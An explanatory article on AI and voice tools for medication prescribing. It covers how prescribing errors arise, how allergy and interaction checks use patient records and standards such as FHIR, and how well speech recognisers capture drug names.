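# AI-assisted medication prescribing: checks against patient records and the effect of voice interfaces on prescribing errors

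## How prescribing errors arise and what electronic checks do

AI-assisted medication prescribing uses software that interprets ordinary language to help a clinician order a medicine. The clinician may dictate the order, hold a short spoken exchange with the software, or talk to the patient while a program listens and drafts the paperwork. The order then goes into an electronic prescribing system (also called computerised order entry in hospitals), where clinicians enter medicine orders as structured data. Most such systems include decision support, which checks each order against drug information and the patient's record and warns the prescriber of any conflict.

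A prescribing error is a mistake in choosing or writing a medicine order, such as the wrong drug, dose, route or duration, or a drug the patient should not have. Medication error is a broader term that also covers mistakes at every later stage, such as a pharmacist dispensing the wrong box or a nurse giving a dose twice. An adverse drug event is harm to a patient from a medicine, whether or not anyone made a mistake. For example, a first allergic reaction to a correctly prescribed antibiotic is an adverse drug event.

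### From the decision to the pharmacy

Suppose a hospital doctor on a ward round decides that a patient with a chest infection needs an antibiotic. Errors can arise before the doctor touches a computer. The doctor may not know that the chosen drug interacts with the patient's warfarin, or may have forgotten the penicillin allergy the patient mentioned on admission. Later, at a workstation, the doctor opens a record, searches for the drug, picks a product from a list, enters the dose, route, frequency and duration, reads or dismisses any warnings, and signs. A pharmacist reviews the order and supplies the drug, and a nurse gives it.

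*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning errors from execution errors. In a planning error, the clinician intends the wrong action because of a gap in knowledge or a misapplied rule. In an execution error, the plan is sound but the clinician carries it out wrongly, either through a slip, such as clicking on the wrong medicine, or through a lapse, such as forgetting to withhold a drug after an abnormal blood result. Prescribing a drug without knowing about an interaction is a planning error, forgetting a patient's allergy is a lapse, and opening the wrong patient's record is usually a slip.

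In May 2024, a three-week-old baby died after a doctor prescribed sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride, at about five times the recommended dose. The doctor confirmed in court that they had chosen the wrong drug from a drop-down menu, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*. Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety, told the journal that the point at which such mix-ups happen has probably moved. On paper, the doctor usually had the right drug in mind but wrote it illegibly, and someone at the pharmacy or on the ward misread it. With menus, the doctor tends to select the wrong drug when prescribing. That makes the pharmacist's job harder in one respect, because a legible order for the wrong drug at a plausible dose gives little reason for suspicion.

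Orders that clinicians cancel and promptly re-enter give some idea of the mix of slips. In one large New York health system, clinicians placed about 5.46 million medicine orders in 2018 and cancelled 259,171 of them within half an hour. Spector and colleagues found that the same clinician had re-entered 81,506 of these with a detail changed. The change was to the dose in 20,153 orders, the frequency in 12,353, the route in 5,556 and the duration in 418, and most of the rest were unclassified. Another 5,764 orders, roughly one in 950 medicine orders, reappeared under a different patient's name. These figures are a decent guide to real mistakes. When the researchers telephoned clinicians about 151 changed frequencies, 130 turned out to be errors.

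But the method detects only errors that a clinician notices within minutes. A prescriber who does not know about an interaction has no reason to cancel the order, so planning errors must be badly under-represented. Wrong durations may look rare only because nobody notices them that quickly.

Spector and colleagues cite prompt interviews with clinicians who had placed wrong-patient orders, in which interruption explained 80.6% of cases. Clicking the neighbouring name in a list, which experts once blamed for these errors, explained 10.6%. The role of interruption is relevant to voice tools.

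### How many errors, and how much harm

The broadest recent estimate comes from a World Health Organization review of 100 studies and 487,162 patients, *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024). It found that about one patient in 20 suffers preventable harm from medicines, and that about a quarter of this harm is severe or potentially life-threatening. About 53% of the preventable harm arose at the ordering or prescribing stage. Most of the evidence came from hospitals, so the figure is a poor guide to general practice.

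Errors are much more common than harm, and their reported rates vary greatly. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of children in hospital and found an error in 28% of prescriptions. The pooled studies include one from a Malaysian ward that found a rate of 1.5% and one from an Indian neonatal unit that found 65.6%. Both took their definition of an error from the same American pharmacists' society, but one team watched staff at work and the other reviewed medical records. *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers* (Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier reviews put the median rate for adults and children on paper charts between 7% and 32% of orders.

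Professionals do not agree on what a prescribing error is. *What is a prescribing error?* (Dean, Barber and Schachter, 2000), the source of the definition that Koskiniemi and colleagues adopt, defines it as an unintended result of a prescribing decision, or of writing the prescription, that makes treatment less likely to be timely and effective or raises the risk of harm compared with accepted practice. A panel of British clinicians and risk managers accepted this definition, then applied it to 42 scenarios. They agreed that 24 were prescribing errors and that five were not, but reached no consensus on the other 13.

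*Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden* estimates that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year, of which 72% have little or no potential for harm. The other 66 million might matter clinically. Panagioti and colleagues quote an estimate that definitely preventable harm caused or contributed to 1,708 deaths a year in England. These figures can all be right because they measure different things, but the choice of measure can change how well a new prescribing tool appears to perform. A study that counts every missing duration as an error will make software that refuses an order without one look better, while a study that counts only dangerous errors may find no difference.

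### What the software checks

An electronic check looks up what is known to conflict with the coded drug in the order, then searches the fields of the patient's record for a match. The table lists the five most common checks.

| Check | What the software compares | Example of a conflict | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | The drug and its relatives with recorded allergies | Amoxicillin for a patient allergic to penicillin | The allergy, as a code |
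| Drug interaction | The drug with the patient's other medicines | Citalopram with metoclopramide | A complete medicines list |
| Drug and disease | The drug with recorded diagnoses | A non-selective beta-blocker in asthma | The diagnosis, as a code |
| Dose range | Dose and frequency with safe limits | A tenfold overdose of digoxin | Nothing for a general limit; age, weight or kidney function for a personal one |
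| Duplicate | The drug with existing orders | Paracetamol on top of a combined painkiller that contains it | A complete medicines list |

Several of these examples come from a test of prescribing systems run by the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals on safety. Hospitals enter invented patients and orders and note which warnings appear. The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) distinguish warnings that apply to any patient, such as one against giving hydroxyzine into a vein, from warnings that depend on the patient, such as one against nitrofurantoin in severe kidney failure. A voice tool with no connection to the patient's record can give only the first kind.

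Leapfrog classes drug interaction warnings as general because the same pair of drugs is a bad idea for any patient. But the software can only warn about an interaction if both drugs are on its list for that patient, and a medicine prescribed at another clinic may be missing.

Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) sets the passing standard for the test at warnings for 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, so a hospital can pass with a system that misses four in ten. PSQH's *The Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* describes an earlier version with separate categories for allergy and duplicate checks. The 2025 list has neither category, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a system performs either check.

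When a check finds a conflict, it usually shows a warning, which the prescriber can override to let the order go ahead. A hard stop instead blocks the order until the prescriber changes it or obtains an exception.

### Allergy, intolerance and contraindication

An allergy is a reaction that involves the immune system. An intolerance is an unwanted reaction that does not, such as an upset stomach from an antibiotic. Many intolerances are merely unpleasant, and a doctor may reasonably prescribe the drug again. A contraindication is any fact about the patient that makes a drug unsafe for them. A serious allergy is one example, and asthma or another medicine the patient takes can also be one.

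Doctors cannot always tell a drug allergy from an intolerance without investigation, according to NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England. Its guideline therefore treats any reaction with features compatible with an immune mechanism as a drug allergy. GP Connect's *Guidance for populating and consuming the AllergyIntolerance resource*, a specification for sharing British general practice records, also allows for this uncertainty. It provides a field for "allergy" or "intolerance", which the sender can leave out when the type is unknown, and gives every entry the status "unconfirmed".

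Errors in a patient's allergy record can steer prescribers away from a suitable drug or let a dangerous one through. If a clinician records an old stomach upset as a penicillin allergy, the check will warn later prescribers against penicillin even when it is the best drug. NHS Northamptonshire ICB's *Drug Allergy Documentation and Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2025) warns of harm from the second-line drugs given instead. If an allergy is missing or recorded under the wrong drug, the check gives no warning. In November 2025 a national safety alert described staff who had recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug that appears just above penicillin in an alphabetical list. The Pharmaceutical Journal explains that some allergy screens show only individual drugs, so typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine. An order for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin,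 would then pass the allergy check.

Free text has a similar effect. A human reader understands a note that the patient "came out in a rash with amoxicillin", but a conventional check matches codes and would miss it. This is why the NHS's *Core Information Standard* stresses coded information on the substance that caused the reaction.

### Four kinds of speech tool

Dictation turns speech into text without prompting for missing details, so a duration the doctor leaves out will also be missing from the text. The checks in the table cannot run until a person or another program converts the text into coded fields.

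Lookup tools answer questions about drugs but don't write orders. IBM built an early conversational one, Watson Assistant, into the drug reference Micromedex, where users typed their questions. In *Artificial intelligence-based conversational agent to support medication prescribing* (2020), Preininger, South and colleagues, all IBM employees, examined 400 queries and judged 288 answerable. The assistant linked 231 of these, or 80%, to the right topic. A spoken version would add the risk of misrecognizing the drug's name. With either version, the clinician still has to apply the answer to the patient and enter the order separately.

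In *Spoken Dialogue System for Medical Prescription Acquisition on Smartphone*, Kocabiyikoglu, Portet and colleagues (2023) describe a system they built in Grenoble. It takes a spoken order, asks for any missing information, reads back a structured version and asks the prescriber to confirm it.

An ambient drafting tool listens to the whole consultation and drafts notes, letters or orders for the clinician to approve. Because nobody addresses the software directly, it has to infer which of the drugs mentioned the doctor means to prescribe. NHS England urged clinicians in January 2026 to use such tools.

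The best argument for speech is that doctors can enter orders where and when they make them. Prescribing software often runs only on desktop computers away from the patient, as Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues describe, so doctors on their rounds write orders on paper or pass them on verbally, and someone enters them later. Each copying step can introduce an error, such as a lost decimal point or a mix-up between two patients. Speaking the order into a phone at the bedside avoids the copying. Speaking a drug's full name may also avoid misplaced clicks, at least when the software does not respond with a menu.

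Drug names that look alike on a list often sound alike too. Julia Scott, a hospital pharmacist and informatics officer, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that ambient tools bring back the hazards of verbal orders, because the software may render penicillin as penicillamine or fail to recognise "cipro" as ciprofloxacin. Dialogue systems can catch some of these errors by reading the order back, but every extra question lengthens the task and leaves more room for the interruptions that cause most wrong-patient orders. A phone also shows less than a workstation, so a doctor may never see the medicines list where they would have noticed a second anticoagulant. Both worries are plausible inferences from how people work, but only experiments can show how large the risks are.

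### Speaking, structuring and checking

An example from Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues shows why the word "voice" is too broad. A prescriber asks aloud for ofloxacin, an antibiotic, 200 mg in two injections a day. The software identifies the exact product and asks how long the treatment should last, and the prescriber answers "7 days". The software then warns that the patient's existing illnesses mean the drug should not be used, and the prescriber cancels the order.

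The doctor entered the order by speech, but the same safeguards would have worked with a typed order. The system caught the missing duration because a structured order has a compulsory field for it, and stopped the dangerous order because it checked it against the patient's record. A hospital that moved from paper to this system might therefore see fewer errors and attribute the drop to speech, when the form and the checks produced all of it. The Leapfrog Group cites studies from the 1990s in which errors fell sharply after a Boston hospital introduced electronic ordering, and attributes the fall to structured orders and medication checks. Electronic ordering there already combined those two changes, and a voice system adds speech as a third.

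A fair study of speaking would have one group of prescribers speak and another type, using the same form with the same checks. A study of structuring would compare free dictation with spoken orders that have compulsory fields, and a study of checking would compare orders with the warnings on and off. The three effects would not simply add up, because a check cannot run on an order without structure, and a prescriber who gets a warning at the bedside can ask the patient, for example, what happened the last time they took penicillin.

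## How a spoken order is matched to a drug and checked against the patient's record

In the Grenoble prototype, the phone mainly records speech and displays results. The doctor presses a button and speaks, and the recording goes to a server inside the hospital. The server connects to Thesorimed, a French drug database, and to the hospital's prescribing software, which holds the patient's record. Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues built the system as a chain of separate programs. This makes it easier to trace a fault to one program, but an early mistake affects every later step.

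### From speech to a product code

In the ofloxacin example, speech recognition turns "ofloxacin 200 mg, 2 injections per day" into text. A second program then identifies what the speaker wants to do, such as start a prescription or change a detail, and labels the important words. It marks ofloxacin as a generic name, 200 mg as the strength and two injections as the amount to give. The developers defined 39 labels, some for rarer details such as the minimum gap between doses.

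Prescribing software needs one exact product, but the order is still only words. On a desktop computer the doctor would choose the product from a long list, which would be slow on a phone, so the prototype narrows the list using what the doctor has already said. It searches Thesorimed for the drug's name and, if several products match, adds the strength, then the form, then the route. The doctor didn't say "intravenous", but "200 mg" and "injections" leave only one match, a solution for infusion. The server then attaches that product's code from a national scheme, and every later step uses the code.

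How much detail the doctor must give depends on the drug. Celluvisc comes in one strength, so its name is enough. For Doliprane, a brand of paracetamol, "500 mg tablets" could mean ordinary or effervescent tablets, so the phone shows a list and the doctor taps one. As with a drop-down menu, the doctor may tap the wrong item. If nothing matches, the system asks the doctor to start again, which is annoying but safe. It is more dangerous when the software mishears a name as that of another real drug, because the search then finds a match.

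### Questions, summary and confirmation

Next, the system prompts for any missing details that French prescribing rules require. For ofloxacin, the missing detail was the duration. These prompts can be too exacting. In one logged session, a participant ordered paracetamol four times a day, and the system prompted for more specific times. The participant listed four times of day, then rejected the resulting order nearly two minutes after first speaking.

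The phone waits until it has all the required details, then shows the full product name, the route and "2 injections per day everyday for 1 week", and asks for confirmation. When the search has found a single product, as it did here, the doctor cannot see which drug the software has selected until this summary appears.

The server then sends the structured order to the prescribing software, which checks it against the patient's record. In the ofloxacin example, this check produces the warning that leads the doctor to cancel. Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues also show a screen for alprazolam, a sedative, where the daily total exceeds the usual limit. The prescriber can change that order or keep it and add a comment justifying it.

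Both examples show how the design should work and are not results from the team's trial with 55 participants. The orders in that trial were not linked to specific patients, so it could not test whether the allergy and disease checks work on spoken orders.

### Standard records and the moments when checks run

The Grenoble team connected its prototype to one French prescribing product. A tool meant for many hospitals would more likely use FHIR, a set of formats for exchanging health data that the standards organisation HL7 publishes. FHIR has separate formats for medicine orders and allergies.

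HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* allows one drug per order, so a doctor who asks for amoxicillin and paracetamol in one sentence has made two requests. Each must include a patient, a medicine, a status such as "draft", and an intent. The intent distinguishes a proposal from an actual order, which is useful for an ambient tool that only infers what the doctor wants. The dosage is optional, so a voice tool could produce a valid FHIR order with no dose or duration unless its designers add compulsory questions like those in Grenoble.

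HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance* defines the allergy format, which has a field for the code of a substance or a class of substances, such as penicillins. Other fields record how certain the allergy is and how dangerous a future reaction could be. This danger is separate from the severity of the past reaction. For example, HL7 treats moderate breathing difficulty as a sign of high danger and a severe rash as a sign of low danger. An allergy that testing has ruled out is marked "refuted".

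FHIR also distinguishes "no known allergies" from "not asked". A checking program that receives only an empty list cannot distinguish the two, and gives no warning in either case. FHIR makes even the allergy code optional. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, makes the field mandatory but lets it contain plain text, which a rule cannot match, instead of a code.

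A companion standard, HL7's *CDS Hooks*, lets prescribing software ask a separate checking service for advice at set moments, called hooks. HL7's *Order Select* describes the hook that fires when a clinician has chosen a drug but may not have entered the dose, and its *order-sign* describes the one that fires when the order is complete and ready to sign. Each time, the software sends the patient's identifier and all the unsigned orders from the session, so the service can catch a clash between two drugs ordered together. The service returns any warning as a short message called a "card".

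The equivalent moments in a spoken order are the match to a product code and the final confirmation. An allergy check needs only the drug and the patient, so it could run as soon as the server finds the code. In the ofloxacin example, a disease check at that point would have spared the doctor the question about duration. A dose check can't run until the doctor has specified the dose.

HL7's *CDS Service Specification*, a guide to building drug interaction checks, recommends showing a warning when the drug is selected, on the grounds that a warning in the middle of a decision should take less mental effort and work better. This is plausible, but the guide presents it as an opinion. The guide also explains how to avoid repeating the warning at signing, but notes that the repeat could help in a teaching hospital, where a junior doctor selects the drug and a senior one signs.

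A checking service can use only the data it receives. In one of the guide's examples, a patient has agreed to share their use of an antidepressant only with the mental health provider who prescribed it. When another clinician selects warfarin, the service gives no warning about the antidepressant because it can access only the records that clinician can. The guide advises against giving the service wider access without a special procedure.

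### An amoxicillin order, step by step

Suppose a doctor says "amoxicillin 500 mg, one capsule three times a day for five days". The patient's record contains an active allergy to penicillins, coded as a class. With a tool that uses these standards, the check would run as follows:

1. The server transcribes the speech, labels the details and finds the code for the 500 mg capsule.
2. It creates a draft order with that code and the patient's identifier, and the hook for a newly selected drug fires.
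3. The checking service retrieves the patient's allergies and ignores any marked as refuted or entered in error.
4. It looks up the capsule's active ingredient, amoxicillin, and finds that it belongs to the penicillin class.
5. The class matches the recorded allergy, so the service returns a warning.
6. The doctor asks the patient what happened last time. If the answer is swelling and trouble breathing, the doctor cancels the order and chooses a different type of antibiotic.

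Step 4 needs a database of drug relationships because a computer can't tell from the words "amoxicillin capsule" alone that the drug is a penicillin. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* describes a system at two Boston hospitals that used the same logic. The system warned of a definite match when the patient was allergic to the drug ordered, and of a probable match when the patient was allergic to a related drug, such as codeine when the order was for oxycodone.

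The codes must also be compatible. An American order may use RxNorm, a list of drug codes, while the patient's allergy record uses SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for clinical records. Unless the service can translate between them, it will find no match and give no warning, even though both entries are correct.

### A fixed rule or a language model

The amoxicillin check is a fixed rule, so the same data always produce the same result, and a pharmacist can find out why it did or didn't produce a warning. But it uses only coded data, so it would still produce the warning for a patient who has taken amoxicillin safely twice since the original reaction, and would miss an allergy that appears only in a letter.

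A large language model, an AI model trained on text, can read records and answer in ordinary language. It could help with both patients by finding the letter or pointing out the two uneventful courses. HL7's guide to interaction checks allows builders to use machine learning models in place of coded rules. A language model can overlook a line in a long record. It can also hallucinate, which *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* defines as producing fluent text that sounds correct but is factually wrong. An invented allergy takes the doctor a minute to check, but the doctor has no obvious reason to check a false statement that the record contains no allergy.

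Rules are useful even if models are good at this task. If one model both interprets the order and checks it, the same misunderstanding can affect both steps, whereas a separate rule tends to fail for different reasons. A hospital can also test a rule thoroughly before use, by entering every penicillin product for an invented patient with a penicillin allergy and seeing which ones produce a warning.

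A designer might therefore let a language model handle the conversation and explain warnings, while rules alone decide whether a warning appears. The Grenoble prototype already works roughly like this, with smaller and older models. Its dialogue program chooses among 31 actions, the drug must be listed in Thesorimed, and the prescribing software does the checking. However, the models can still pass on the wrong drug in this arrangement.

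A model can still help with free-text allergies by turning notes into codes that rules can match. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (2025) describes MiADE, software that reads typed notes and produces SNOMED CT allergy entries with the reaction and its severity. A model could also add warnings, but never remove one that a rule has produced. The model in *Natural Language Processing for Enhanced Clinical Decision Support in Allergy Verification* (2025), which compares allergies in Spanish notes with prescriptions, missed about a quarter of the true cases. It would be a poor replacement for rules, but it could add warnings about allergies that rules cannot detect.

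More warnings also mean more interruptions, and some researchers want to remove warnings instead. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses records of earlier doses to find patients who have tolerated a drug. The method stores each finding as an explicit fact, so a hospital can check why a warning was dropped. This seems a safer way to reduce false alarms than using a language model to judge each warning.

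### What the record leaves out

*Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) compared a Madrid hospital's allergy records with those in primary care. The two systems do not update each other automatically. Of 223 patients with a medicine allergy on record, 94 had it only in the hospital system and 36 only in primary care. Another 88 had an allergy in both, but for 12 of them the two systems named entirely different drugs. The other five had theirs recorded only in free text. One patient in the study went into anaphylactic shock after receiving amoxicillin. No warning had appeared because the allergy was missing from the electronic record.

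Bakor and Ramírez report that the two systems agreed less often than chance would predict. This is largely because they chose only patients with an allergy on record somewhere, so the systems could almost never agree that a patient had none. The raw counts are more useful. A check using the hospital system would have found some allergy for 182 of the 223 patients (82%), and a check using the primary care system would have found one for 124 (56%). Even these shares are probably too high for allergic patients in general, because the sample leaves out anyone whose allergy was never recorded.

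Splits like this can occur within a single organisation. *Documentation of Drug and Non‐Drug Allergies in Public Hospital Electronic Health Records* (Lee Qiyu, Harnik and Gore, 2025) surveyed British hospital trusts and counted 61 record systems, with 44 trusts running more than one. The paper also cites an analysis of 744 allergy incidents in the United States, in which incomplete or inaccurate records contributed to about half.

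Medicine lists have similar gaps. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (2026) studied older patients who take many medicines. Combining its results with Norwegian and Swedish ones, it concludes that patients and professionals give different accounts for 70–80% of patients and 20–40% of medicines. The study's own figures include differences in dose or frequency, so they overstate how often a drug is missing altogether.

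In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation* (2025), a study of only 65 patients, doctors recorded 189 medicines at admission, while a pharmacist found 334. An interaction check based on the doctors' lists would have missed at least 145 of the 334, or 43%. Lists can also include drugs that the patient stopped taking long ago, which produce needless warnings.

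Many recorded penicillin allergies are false, and many date from a vaguely remembered childhood rash. About 5.6% of the British population has a penicillin allergy label, according to *P62 Penicillin allergy de-labelling as part of medication history taking* (Hutchinson, Tariq and Denman, 2026). *Penicillin Allergy, Really?* (2026) states that up to 20% of hospital patients report a penicillin allergy, and that about 95% of those whom specialists evaluate can tolerate the drug.

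But doctors do not test a random sample of patients. *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling* (2025), a review of programmes for removing these labels, includes one in China that removed 90% of 372 labels and one in the United States that removed 45% of 33. In *PEN-DEL* (2026), a hospital project with older patients, staff judged 34 of 87 patients suitable and removed the label from 24. One of the 24 later developed an extensive itchy rash, and staff restored the label. So even if 19 labels in 20 are false, a doctor cannot tell from the warning alone whether a particular patient's label is true.

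Removing a false allergy label can also fail if only one record is corrected. If a hospital marks the allergy as refuted but the general practitioner's record still has the old entry, the next check against that record will produce the same warning.

### The chance of stopping a dangerous order

Suppose a doctor orders a drug to which the patient is truly allergic. For the check to stop the order, the software must capture the right drug (C), the record must contain the allergy as a coded entry (R), the rule must fire (F), and the prescriber must heed the warning (H). The chance that all four happen is:

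P(stopped) = P(C) × P(R | C) × P(F | C, R) × P(H | C, R, F)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each term is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. The table shows the results for 1,000 such orders, using illustrative probabilities rather than measurements from any system.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Orders still on course to be stopped | Orders stopped if this step alone were perfect |
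|---|---|---|---|
| Software captures the right drug | 0.95 | 950 | 380 |
| Record contains the allergy as a code | 0.80 | 760 | 451 |
| Rule fires | 0.95 | 722 | 380 |
| Prescriber heeds the warning | 0.50 | 361 | 722 |

The result is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.36, so the check stops little more than a third of the dangerous orders, even though each step works at least half the time. With these figures, flawless speech recognition would stop only 19 more of the 1,000, and a complete allergy record would stop 90 more. The largest gain, 361 more, would come from prescribers always responding correctly.

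The steps also affect one another. A hospital could raise the second figure by coding every doubtful allergy, but the extra false warnings might lead prescribers to ignore more of the true ones. Typed orders have the same four steps, except that the prescriber may choose the wrong item from a menu instead of being misheard. The formula leaves out the pharmacist, the nurse and the patient, any of whom may catch an error that the software misses.

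Poor drug capture does more harm than its small effect in the table suggests. In some of the 50 orders that fail at the first step, the software will find no match and ask the doctor to start again, but in others it will select the wrong drug. Suppose the doctor asks for penicillin and the software captures penicillamine. The service searches the record for an allergy to penicillamine, finds none and gives no warning. That result is correct for penicillamine, but the service has not checked for an allergy to penicillin. The doctor may take the lack of a warning to mean that the patient can have penicillin, and the patient may receive penicillamine, which they don't need.

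Suppose that one in 20 of the drugs doctors intend to order would trigger a true allergy, and that the rule never gives a false warning. Based on the table's figures, when the software captures the right drug, it warns in 76% of the dangerous cases (0.80 × 0.95). If it then gives no warning, the chance that the intended drug is dangerous falls from one in 20 to about one in 80. After a mishearing, the chance stays at one in 20, because no warning is equally likely whether the intended drug is dangerous or safe.

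Checking the drug against the reason for the prescription could catch some of these mix-ups. The FHIR order format has an optional field for that reason, so a rule could flag an order for penicillamine to treat a sore throat. Without such a rule, the doctor has to notice the wrong name on the summary before confirming.

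## Laboratory tests of how well machines hear drug names

The worked example in the previous section assumed that software captures the right drug 95% of the time. Laboratory tests of this step have produced widely varying results, partly because researchers score different things. Some count errors in every word of a transcript, some count only errors in medical terms, and others check whether the exact drug name ended up in a database.

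### Word error rate

The usual score for a speech recogniser is its word error rate. This compares the program's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (words replaced + words omitted + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a doctor says, "Please start hydroxyzine 25 milligrams by mouth three times a day for five days and review her on Friday morning." The order has 20 words, and its only medical term is hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that relieves itching. The table shows how three faulty transcripts would score.

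| What the recogniser gets wrong | Word error rate | Error rate for medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Omits "please", "and" and "her" | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Writes "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine" | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Writes "75" for "25" | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The first transcript has the highest word error rate, but its errors are harmless. The second is 95% correct, but its error would result in the patient getting hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

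Swaps like this can be hard to spot. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) explains that a recogniser selects the most probable sequence of words that fits the sounds, so its substitutions tend to sound like what the speaker said. Some also make sense to a reader.

Real recordings show the same weakness in word error rate as a measure. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to 272 simulated consultations, then had a language model write structured notes from the transcripts. A second language model rated the notes against a reference that physicians had checked. Mild, steady background noise raised the word error rate only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of unsafe notes doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. In one noisy transcript, "two hours" became "two days". Another included the words "I take Metformin" from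 a patient with a sore ankle, who had never mentioned this diabetes drug. An ambient tool could add such a drug to the patient's medicines list.

### Scoring only the medical terms

*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) describes a free scoring tool that uses a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The tool removes everything not on the list from both the reference transcript and the recogniser's transcript, then calculates the error rate on what remains. A name of several words counts as one term, so a recogniser that writes "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" gets no credit for "insulin".

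Other medical scores use an AI model to pick out the relevant words, so their results can change when someone updates that model. With a fixed list, two laboratories that use it on the same transcripts get the same score.

Behling tested small speech recognisers on two sets of recordings. One has accented English with many drug names, and the other has the doctors' side of 57 mock primary care consultations, where only 2.7% of the words are medical terms.

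| Recogniser | Accented speech: all words | Accented speech: medical terms | Consultations: all words | Consultations: medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

MedASR, which Google trained on doctors' dictation, made the fewest errors on medical terms in the accented recordings. In the consultations, it made far more errors than the other models overall but about as many on medical terms, because most of its extra errors were in ordinary words. The overall error rate is therefore a misleading measure of how well it recognises medical terms compared with the others. Behling also compressed Moonshine, as a developer might to fit it on a phone, which raised its medical error rate on the accented speech from 30.6% to 34.4%.

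These figures are reference points for users of the tool, and larger recognisers or better settings might do better. The type of speech also makes a big difference. *MedASR* (Wu, Variani and colleagues, 2026) reports overall word error rates of 5.4% to 9.9% for the MedASR recogniser on dictation from four specialties. The recogniser had an advantage in this test because the recordings came from the same collection as its training data, though from different speakers.

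A system can also recognise drug names well despite a high overall error rate. In *Speech recognition for medical conversations* (2017), a recogniser built for consultations got 18.3% of all words wrong but recognised 98.2% of the drug names used in treatment.

MedWER's word list excludes bare numbers, so a wrong dose, like the one in the last row of the made-up example, usually doesn't affect the score. MedWER also ignores any drug missing from the list. Behling found that the list contained 79% of the words in the generic names of drugs that British Columbia's public drug plan covers. Behling works for Nordis Tech, which makes a medical dictation product and evaluates it with MedWER.

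### Collecting a drug name in conversation

A dialogue system can ask the speaker to repeat or spell a name, so a score based on a single transcript may underrate it. In *Tau-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) tested whether voice agents, programs that carry out tasks by talking, could collect one piece of information exactly. Each of the 200 tasks was a call about a record with something missing, such as a date, an email address or a medicine. The medicines came from RxNorm, the American list of drug codes.

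The callers were also software. A language model generated their words, and a speech generator spoke them in one of several voices. The callers were unusually helpful. They answered every question, spelled accurately when asked, and corrected the agent if it read back the wrong value. The agent could submit only one answer, which had to match the correct one exactly.

Ray and Barres tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each ran every task three times: in normal conditions, with heavy noise and a poor line, and with a caller who interrupted and restarted sentences. In normal conditions, the agents got 64% of the easier items right and 44% of the harder ones. Individual agents got only 14% to 41% of items right in all three conditions.

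Medicines scored lowest of the ten types of information. Ray and Barres pooled 60 combinations of an agent and a medicine, and the agent got the name right all three times in only one (1.7%), compared with 60% for dates. The 1.7% counts only names that were right on all three tries, so it is not the chance of capturing a drug name in one ordinary call. The paper gives no separate single-try score for medicines.

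An agent that worked from text instead of sound passed all 200 tasks, so the voice agents' trouble was with hearing and correcting the values. Depending on the agent, only 24% to 37% of the wrong values that the voice agents checked ended up correct. The agents corrected 10% of initially wrong values when they did no checking and 35% when they both asked for a spelling and read the value back. The agents chose when to check, so these two groups of values may have differed in other ways.

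Ray and Barres then told the agents to ask for spellings, read every value back and get confirmation before submitting. This raised success in normal conditions by 15 to 37 percentage points and success in all three by 14 to 31 points. It also added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. At that rate, ten orders on a ward round would take a doctor about four minutes longer.

Some calls required two or three items, and one wrong item failed the whole call. These calls succeeded 64% of the time when agents collected all the items and submitted them together, and 82% of the time when the software validated each item before moving on and the agent retried any errors. The test didn't measure the effects of validating and retrying separately. Prescribing software could validate some details this way, for example by rejecting a strength that the drug doesn't come in, but only the doctor knows which drug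 they meant.

### Matching the name against a drug list

The 1.7% is a poor estimate of how often a prescribing tool would capture the right drug, because the agents in this test were not given the list of medicines and had to spell each name correctly from sound alone. A prescribing tool has a list to match against, as the Grenoble prototype does with Thesorimed. If the recogniser writes "hydroxizeen", the software can find hydroxyzine as the nearest name.

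A developer can also give the list to the recogniser, so that it favours the listed words. *Improving Contextual Recognition of Rare Words with an Alternate Spelling Prediction Model* (2022) added likely misspellings to such a list. The recogniser then caught about a third more rare words than it did with a list of correct spellings alone, and nearly twice as many of the words that were absent from the training data. The words were not drug names, but many drug names are also rare.

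However, a recogniser that relies too heavily on the list may output a listed name when the speaker said something else. *Enhancing the Robustness of Contextual ASR to Varying Biasing Information Volumes* (2025) calls this over-biasing. In prescribing, it could replace a harmless misspelling with the name of the wrong drug. For example, the recogniser might transcribe an unclear "hydroxyzine" as "hydralazine", which is also on the list. Both drugs come as 25 mg tablets, so the strength would not reveal the mistake.

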